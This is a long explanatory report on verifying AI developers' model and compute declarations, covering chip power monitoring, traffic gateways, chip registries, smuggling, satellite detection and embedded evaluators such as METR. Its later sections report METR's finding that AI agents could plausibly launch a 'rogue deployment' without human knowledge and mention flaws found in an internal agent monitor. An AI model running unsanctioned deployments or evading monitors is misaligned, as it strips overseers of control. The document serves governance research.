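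Inspectors could watch the recording being made, but they would also need to know what code the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving them temporary access to the code. Because this could expose valuable secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site for a time with restricted communication home. One visit would not be enough. In a rough check by Kimpson, a detector based on a few minutes of recordings from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

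The verifier can also test the monitor by asking the developer to run some training openly. This exposes the fault in the third case, where the detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But when Kimpson mixed training into the recordings used to set the threshold, the detector still caught more than 99% of ordinary training while missing a disguised run completely. The test therefore has to include training that looks as much like declared work as a hidden run would.

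The verifier could avoid relying on the developer's recordings by building a detector on its own chips, but such detectors may not transfer well. Kimpson tested the two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One classified all of the declared prompt reading as training. The other accepted most of it but missed one of the disguised training runs entirely.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the building

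Network taps can provide evidence about what the chips produced. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for all the links between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where someone could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
2. It hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
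3. The developer stores the original contents.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching contents to a sealed facility, where the two sides re-run the declared work to check that it produced them.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, gives the developer a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The developer can then recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets went with them. The gateway also overwrites the headers with random numbers, and a party that controlled these numbers could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

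The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building unnoticed, but it would not detect the run itself. This seriously limits its use for checking a list of internal models, because a developer can train and use a model in the same data centre without moving the weights.

If staff elsewhere used the secret model, their questions and its answers would still pass through the gateway, and none of the developer's declared models could reproduce those answers. But staff use might be a tiny share of the traffic. If only one record in 100,000 came from the secret model, the verifier would need to sample about 320,000 records for a 96% chance of catching it, compared with about 3,200 if the share were one in 1,000.

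A developer could also leak weights a little at a time by hiding them in the small differences that a verifier has to tolerate when it re-runs inference. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, so 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the two terabytes of a model with a trillion weights would get out in less than five days. This is a worst case, in which the developer controls all the output of a fully used data centre. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent progress on this, including software from DeepSeek.

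They leave several other problems to be solved elsewhere:

- finding data centres that nobody has declared
- guarding the building against hidden radios and extra cables
- re-running the work accurately
- deciding whether the declared work follows the rules

They also do not limit incoming hidden messages. Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

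### A system for rivals who trust little

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes such taps in a wider system for agreements between rival states. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The goal is a system that governments could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%.

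The sealed facility would be a guarded room inside the developer's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. It would contain at least three small clusters from different supply chains, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would re-run the sampled work, and the facility would release a verdict only if their results matched. The fast chips that repeat the calculation would not receive the developer's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not copy it. A simpler, more secure device would compare the answers.

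The verifier could also ask the developer to fill a machine's memory with random data, then request pieces of it at unpredictable times. If the machine returned the right pieces fast enough, the verifier would know that the data filled its memory and left no room for an undeclared model. The test would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the machine's solid-state drives had to be filled too.

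Cankaya argues that the system doesn't need to be perfect, because a state cheating in secret would have to evade every check every time to avoid being caught. This is a good argument for combining several imperfect methods, but Cankaya acknowledges two weaknesses. A state could build a copy of the system and practise on it until an attack worked reliably. A faulty chip or software bug could also cause a failed check, so a cheating state could blame a failure on one of these. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, and Cankaya doesn't specify a procedure.

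A reader of the draft objected that rival states would also need a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could together build a data centre without the verifier knowing. Cankaya accepted the point, called the problem very important, and said its solution was more political than technical.

Training is also harder to cover than inference. For inference, the monitored unit can be a group of a few hundred chips, and mostly text and files pass in and out. A large training run sends huge amounts of data between such groups, so the verifier would have to either tap the fast internal cables as well or treat the whole cluster as one unit and see much less of what happens inside it. Cankaya thinks those taps would probably have to record random samples because of the volume of data.

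### Slow links between groups of chips

A verifier could limit this internal traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the links between their groups of 128 chips and the outside at one megabit a second in each direction. Inspectors and cameras would check the networking equipment without seeing any code or data. O'Gara and colleagues describe one version with groups fixed in advance and another with an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or their total bandwidth.

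A limit of one megabit per second allows 125 kilobytes a second, a little more than the 85 kilobytes a second that Scher and Thiergart estimate for text inference. Ordinary training would need about a million times the limit. However, developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique could cut traffic by a factor of 100. With both, training would still need about 13 megabytes a second, roughly 100 times the limit, so a run that depended on these links would take about 100 times as long.

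Under this limit, loading the Llama model into a group's memory would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let each group use a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might not work at all. Scher and Thiergart still rate the approach as highly feasible within two years, and it seems one of the more practical options for chips that a developer declares to be doing only text inference. However, the developer could not use this approach on chips needed for declared training.

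### Declared and undeclared training on one site

A verifier of an inference-only site has to detect whether any training is happening, while a verifier of an AI developer's main data centre has to detect a training run beyond those the developer has declared.

If a secret run occupies 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example data centre, and those chips' power falls by 30% during each exchange, the total chip power changes by about 6%. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, on 1,300 chips, the change is about 0.4%. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the load to 20%, the tracker still raised an alarm every time. But smaller training jobs with their own rhythms took up the rest of the load, so the result doesn't show that the tracker would find a small run on a site that was mostly doing inference. In a separate test, their detectors found a run that shared the load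 equally with unrelated work.

Declared training is a bigger obstacle, because it would trigger the tracker all day. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that identifying which run a rhythm belongs to, and how large that run is, also requires measuring total energy. Converting energy to computing is uncertain, and the same uncertainty limits compute accounting. A developer could help by keeping training and inference in separate halls with separate meters. Any training rhythm in the inference hall would then be suspicious, but an extra run in the training hall could still go unnoticed.

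Comparing signals with recordings of declared work has a different problem on such a site, because a developer's research cluster may run thousands of different experiments, many for the first time. Kimpson's declared work involved a single model of 168 million weights. On a research cluster, inspectors would have to record each new kind of work or investigate the alarm it caused. The method therefore suits large, repetitive inference jobs much better than research.

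The real signals may also differ from those in the tests. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single chip, its power varied by only about 0.4% with each step, because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others and so lacks the pauses that make a large run visible from outside. Their simulation includes those pauses. The training part is based on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real data. They deliberately made the inference noisy, so a real site could be easier to monitor. They plan to test an external meter on a real run with many chips, but do not yet have the equipment.

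### Reinforcement learning that looks like inference

None of these power studies included reinforcement learning, in which much of the work is inference. If one group of chips generates the model's attempts at its tasks and another updates the weights, most of the chips in the run may never do anything that looks like training.

The meter for the whole building probably wouldn't detect such a run reliably. The tracker looks for chips that take steps together about once a second, and Kimpson and colleagues exclude runs that don't. They did simulate one run with an irregular, unsynchronized rhythm, and detection ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the detector. Probes on individual chips are more likely to detect the chips that update the weights. In the closest test, Kimpson and colleagues alternated hidden episodes of training with inference on the same chip, and the detector found even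 the episodes that lasted five seconds. But it can't be expected to flag the chips that only generate attempts.

Bandwidth limits have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that slow links may not delay a run much if most of the computing behind the model goes into generating its training data, because that work only requires sending text.

Taps could help, because a model in training has different weights from any declared model. If a verifier re-ran a sample of its attempts with the declared model, the results should not match. A gateway on the building's outside links could miss attempts that never leave the building, so the taps would have to sit around each group of a few hundred chips, as in Cankaya's system. The re-runs would also have to be very precise, because a secret model that had only just started training from a copy of a declared one would still give many of the same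 answers.

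## Could a training run take place outside the declared data centres?

Meters, taps and chip records cover only the buildings a verifier knows about. Suppose a developer declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and accounts for every chip-hour there. If it also secretly rented 20,000 chips elsewhere for 90 days, it would have 43.2 million chip-hours for an undisclosed training run, and the account for the declared site would still balance.

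To find a training run outside the declared data centres, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's declaration. Chipmakers have sales records, cloud companies have billing records, and satellites can photograph large data centres. This evidence makes it hard for a company to hide a big cluster from its own regulator, but a government could probably hide one with tens of thousands of chips.

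| Where the run could take place | What the verifier could check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | Cloud companies' bills | The developer splits its orders among several companies |
| Partners and subsidiaries | Ownership records and chip purchases | A shell company conceals the real owner |
| Sites abroad | Export papers and inspections | The host country refuses to cooperate |
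| Resold or smuggled chips | Factory output and a registry of chips | Someone puts the missing chips' serial numbers on other machines |
| Many small sites | The same registry | Each site is too small to attract attention |

### Rented chips and borrowed names

Avellar and Grunewald, who propose in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing, would have them report the results twice a year. If *F*ᵢ is the computing that a customer got from company *i*, the verifier needs

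total computing = the sum of *F*ᵢ over all cloud companies,

but each company knows only its own term. Suppose companies had to report any customer that used more than 10 million chip-hours in a quarter. A developer could take 8.64 million from each of five companies, and none of them would report it, although the total would be 43.2 million.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues that Ansari cites, rates the use of billing records as highly feasible because cloud companies already keep them. The records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and no cloud company can see another's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share data, as banks do to detect fraud. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, though a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would allow them to.

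A regulator checking a single developer has an easier task. It could write to all the large cloud companies and ask what they had supplied to that developer, much as financial auditors write to a firm's suppliers.

The developer might rent computing power or buy chips under another name. Cloud companies and chip sellers can ask each large customer who owns it and in what shares, who its directors are, where its sites are and what it plans to use the computing power or chips for. They can then compare the answers with company registers. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checking whether a customer's orders fit its business, since a small biology laboratory with an enormous computing bill would look odd. They expect a sophisticated buyer to get around this check by setting up or acquiring a company with a plausible need for the chips.

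A regulator can demand records from its own country's cloud companies, but it needs another government's help to inspect a data centre abroad. Baker and colleagues point out that an international agreement would need commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI computing, because a developer that wanted to cheat could rent chips in any state that hadn't made them. They suggest using export controls to keep chips in countries that cooperate.

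### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The paper concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

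The verifier would keep a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location, starting from the factories' output, so that it had a list the developer didn't write. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. If a developer had moved 20,000 of its million registered chips to a secret site, each chip chosen would have a 2% chance of being missing. Inspectors who asked to see 114 chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

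The developer might say that the missing chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a developer with a million chips would scrap about 4,500 a year, so a claim of 20,000 would stand out. Inspectors would still need to see the broken chips, because otherwise a developer could report a few thousand working ones as scrap each year.

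A cheaper check is to ask the owner to send particular chips to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose this for exported chips, to show that they are still in the country where they should be. It would be much less useful against a developer with a secret site in the same country, because the developer could remove the chips from their servers there and send them on time. Inspectors looking for a domestic site would have to see the chips running in the declared building.

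Smugglers have deceived inspectors who relied on serial numbers. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen describes a December 2024 news investigation which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro displayed non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with its built-in key.

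The registry would also have to cover chips that companies sold before it existed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and to unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That estimate is a rough judgement, and investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

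### How many chips have gone missing?

Smuggling to China is the best evidence of how easily people can get chips past current controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

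Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

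The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI used parts of that work in its estimate of sales. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

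The cases range from dozens of chips to tens of thousands. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found at least 56 restricted chips in the purchase contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions, often inside large orders for many other products. Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

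The estimates of smuggled chips count those that reached China against US rules. Many went to ordinary businesses, so a smuggled chip isn't necessarily part of a secret training run. China doesn't prohibit their sale, so dealers advertise them and a Chinese regulator could find many of the buyers. A verifier in Washington would find this harder and couldn't rule out that one buyer had collected 100,000 of them.

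### What satellites and electricity records show

A large cluster needs a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI looks for sites in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then uses images, building permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. Images matter because companies control what they announce. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as a source of independent evidence for future AI agreements.

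When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts this at about 15% of the chips that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI had looked only for very large sites, so the other 85% weren't necessarily hidden. *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the research company SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 facilities using property records, permits, power use and satellite data. Epoch AI has continued to expand its work, and its *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China.

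Satellite images are better for finding a building than for counting the chips inside. Epoch AI estimates a building's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and TechSpot reports that this estimate can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. A developer could therefore declare 50,000 chips in a building that holds 100,000, and the images might not contradict it. Inspectors would have to go inside to check the number. Baker and colleagues suggest that they also visit during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure the plans show every room.

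Detection gets much harder for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | What the site looks like | A 90-day run at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
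| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt limit largely on one classifier for satellite images, which detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 1,300 chips could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in 90 days, and the reinforcement learning that turned its base model into R1 could be done in the container.

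Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a 0.1-megawatt site. Cold stores and telephone exchanges also use power around the clock. The verifier would need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the company's records.

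### Many small sites working together

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading one training run over many small sites. This is impractical with ordinary training because the chips exchange gradients at every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then share the total change in their weights, average these changes and continue training from the result.

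Suppose the model has a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes, and the run takes a million steps in 90 days. Each step lasts about eight seconds. Sending two terabytes over a connection of 25 gigabits a second takes about 11 minutes, which is far too long to do after every step. But if the sites exchange changes only every 500 steps, they have more than an hour between exchanges.

Google DeepMind tested a version of this method, Streaming DiLoCo, on models with billions of weights and achieved similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all were in the United States. A government could also build faster links. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post,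 cites Chinese media reports of an optical network that joins data centres in 40 cities and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single site.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers how a network of small, unregistered sites could evade a proposed treaty, also drafted at MIRI. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It would also forbid unregistered sites from training a model together, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

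The remedy was to limit each site's memory as well, to the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s contain. Otherwise, a site could hold about 50 older A100 chips, each about a third as fast as an H100 but with just as much memory. The memory limit reduces that number to 16. Training typically needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so one site could then hold a model of about 80 billion weights. A larger model has to be split across several sites, which must exchange intermediate results for every batch.

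MIRI calculates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to install and repair the chips at each one. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so better training methods could change them.

Spreading the chips across many buildings makes each building less conspicuous, but the developer still has to obtain the chips. Ten thousand sites with 16 chips each would need 160,000 chips, so a registry could reveal that chips were missing even if inspectors never found a site. Baker and colleagues make the same point about tracing chips, and expect site inspections to be less effective against decentralized training. Reinforcement learning would be easier to spread across sites than the run in MIRI's simulation,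 since much of the data sent between sites can be text.

### A listed company and a determined state

A secret cluster is expensive to build. At $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $600 million, before the building, cables and power. A publicly traded company has to record that spending in accounts that outside auditors examine. Its suppliers, landlords and electricity company also have records, which a regulator can compare with those accounts.

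Correct financial accounts don't show that a company has declared all its data centres. A company of Meta's size could openly buy 20,000 chips, about 2% of Meta's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and leave the site that houses them off its AI declaration. Its financial auditors would have no reason to object, so someone has to compare the number of chips in the accounts with the number in the declaration.

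The Supermicro case shows another limit. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors accuse Supermicro cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case, but the company has disclosed two subpoenas from the US financial regulator. If the charges are true, the seller's books recorded real sales but gave a false destination for the servers.

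A state has many more ways to hide a cluster. It can forge permits, tell electricity companies what to report, keep foreign aircraft away and build on military land. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. A state with such reactors might not need the grid to power a hidden cluster.

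An undeclared data centre could also be hidden from satellites under the sea or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state might completely conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea once they were running. But the hardware for large training runs needs frequent repairs, which are extremely difficult under water. Construction and maintenance would also be much easier to detect, by using satellites to watch shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Repairs would be easier in a mine, and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining, though the finished site might be easier to detect than one under the sea.

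### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten say that even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. They set the upper limit at the million or so chips that may be untraceable. They base this judgement on public information and acknowledge that they have not studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

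The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made another estimate for *AI 2040*, its scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimated with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement, that both governments act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might therefore have strong suspicions that they couldn't prove.

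Applied to today's 20.2 million chips, that range is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. At 40% utilization, they could perform between 6 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The lower figure is six times the EU's threshold, and the higher one is nine times California's. The same commenter's median estimate for the secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which a reply says is before allowing for detection. That is over 7% of today's chips, so the commenter seems to assume a much larger stock by the time of the agreement.

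Other summaries of the same work are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and searches for large sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. Either figure would be a remarkable success, but 1.5% of today's chips is about 300,000.

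The plan tolerates this remainder because a project with so few chips would progress slowly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. That delay may be enough for an agreement meant to prevent such an explosion, but a list of models could still be incomplete, because the hidden project could train an undeclared model in its first few months.

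The decade is also not an estimate of how long the project would stay hidden, and smuggling cases give only a rough idea of that. Epoch AI reports that, according to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors announced the arrest about ten months later, in March 2026. Officials had become suspicious earlier and had put some shipments on hold, so the announcement date overstates how long the smuggling went unnoticed. But a buyer who started using the servers immediately could have finished three 90-day training runs before the announcement.

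## What can staff, outside evaluators and whistleblowers reveal about missing models?

A developer can hide a rented cluster from satellites and leave it out of a declaration, but someone still has to pay for the chips and start the training jobs, and anyone who uses the finished model has to know where to find it. A person with access to the company's internal records could therefore find a missing model much more directly than someone monitoring power use could. Several outside evaluators now work inside AI companies and have seen some of the records they would need, but so far they have mostly used them to answer other questions.

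### Where a missing model would leave a trace

Large developers use a job scheduler, a program that assigns chips to each job and records who submitted it, when it ran and how many chips it used. Other departments keep records for their own purposes, and any of these records could reveal a model missing from the developer's list.

| Record | What could reveal the model | How the developer might hide it |
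|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | A large job that matches no declared run | Label the job as inference, or run it under a separate scheduler |
| Weight storage | Terabytes of files in the format of a large model, with no entry on the list | Keep the files on a system that the evaluator can't search |
| Access logs | Staff or software loading a model with an unfamiliar name | Give the secret model the name of a declared one |
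| Budgets and invoices | Payments for chips or training data that no declared run used | Charge them to another project |
| Staff messages | Code names, or complaints about losing chips to an unknown team | Discuss the project somewhere else |

An evaluator would start with these records and check that the declaration accounts for them, as financial auditors do when they look for missing debts. The example data centre provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so at most 2,160 jobs could have used more than 100,000 chip-hours each, and the evaluator could check them all. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1 reportedly used 147,000 chip-hours, so a job of that size would be checked.

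A developer could split that run into a hundred smaller jobs, so the evaluator also has to trace the weights from job to job. If one job saves a checkpoint and another loads it, both belong to the same run. The storage system's logs show these links, so the evaluator can add up the chip-hours along each chain of jobs and ask the developer for the matching entry in the declaration.

The scheduler's administrators could delete all record of a job, but the chips would then appear idle at a time when the power meters or the cloud company's bill showed them working. To hide a run well, a developer would have to alter the scheduler's records, the storage logs and the accounts consistently, which would probably involve people in several departments.

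### The pilot at four companies

METR ran the first exercise of this kind to cover several companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their "most capable internal model(s)", including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about how fast AI was improving and how staff used and monitored it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented.

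The companies chose which models to provide. METR might have noticed an inconsistency, such as figures on a company's pace of progress that implied a better model than the one it had supplied. But the report's summary doesn't mention any search of job schedulers or stored weights, so METR seems to have relied on the companies' word that these were their most capable models. Even if they were, a company could have had several slightly weaker models that it never mentioned.

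Companies could also leave the pilot without any announcement at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. The report names four participants and would read the same if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor.

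The pilot's main finding suggests that a company may not know about everything running on its own chips. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not have made the deployment very hard to shut down, but expected their ability to do so to grow considerably within months. Even an honest company would leave such a deployment out of its declaration, because nobody there would know about it.

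Monitoring records may not reveal a missing model either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a summary of a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

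### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

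This data included some of what a verifier would need to check a list of models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as having received benchmark scores for internal models and figures for training compute in each research area. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. With those dates, unreleased models could go on the same timeline as public ones. However, a model available only to a small team would have no such date.

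Mowshowitz notes that including the recent unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the rate of progress since October 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Leaving a model off a list can therefore mislead people about how fast AI is improving.

METR did not try to test whether Anthropic had shown it every model, and the terms would have made that difficult. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them. Partway through, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and improving its models' abilities. That check would have been the closest thing to compute accounting in the exercise, because it would have required a total for the company's computing and some account of what each part was for.

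The access was more useful for checking accuracy. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

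### Could an evaluator announce a missing model?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

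This is a reasonable way to protect a training method, but it could also conceal a missing model. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which by definition includes the existence of an undisclosed model. If METR had found one, Anthropic could apparently have removed the finding from the report, and METR could have told readers only that something important was missing. Giving a regulator the full report would avoid this problem. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could get the evidence to legislators without giving it to competitors.

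Anthropic has since set narrower terms for redaction. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace.
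- They can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic can't veto their findings.
- Anthropic can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in each category.

METR could now learn much more by investigating for itself. But its access is modelled on that of the risk teams, so if managers hid a model from those teams, METR would probably not see it either. Anthropic also gives "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material, and a public finding that the list was incomplete would probably depend on that information.

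OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor whose agreement covers one model or one safeguard has no reason to open the job scheduler and look for other models. An agreement that covered training runs from the day they started would be better for finding undisclosed models, because the company has to set aside chips at that point.

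### What bank examiners can do

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of the resident examiners who work inside large American banks. Both arrangements place people in the company's offices and let them use its records, but the bank examiners have far more power.

A bank can't negotiate the scope of an examination. Federal law lets examiners of national banks investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is punishable by up to five years in prison, and making false entries in the bank's books can lead to a much longer sentence. METR's access, by contrast, depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing. But METR can publish its conclusions, whereas bank examination reports are confidential.

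Even with these powers, examiners can miss what a bank leaves out of its reports. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives run from its London office. The main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. They had the right to see the portfolio, but they relied on the bank's reports to decide where to look. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had not told them how fast the portfolio was growing and had left its results out of some routine reports. The regulator began to investigate seriously only after newspapers reported on the trades.

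Six evaluators at an AI company could easily make the same mistake. To measure the risk, the company's board could authorize ten training runs, deliberately leave them off the list without telling the evaluators, and see how many they found. Staff would hide a real secret more carefully, so the result would be an upper limit on the share of real omissions the evaluators would find.

### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

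Critics of these arrangements can cite many of METR's own disclosures. METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies. During the pilot, this influenced its decision to offer a silent exit, and it objected only to fairly important redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic before or during the assessment there, received an offer and turned it down.

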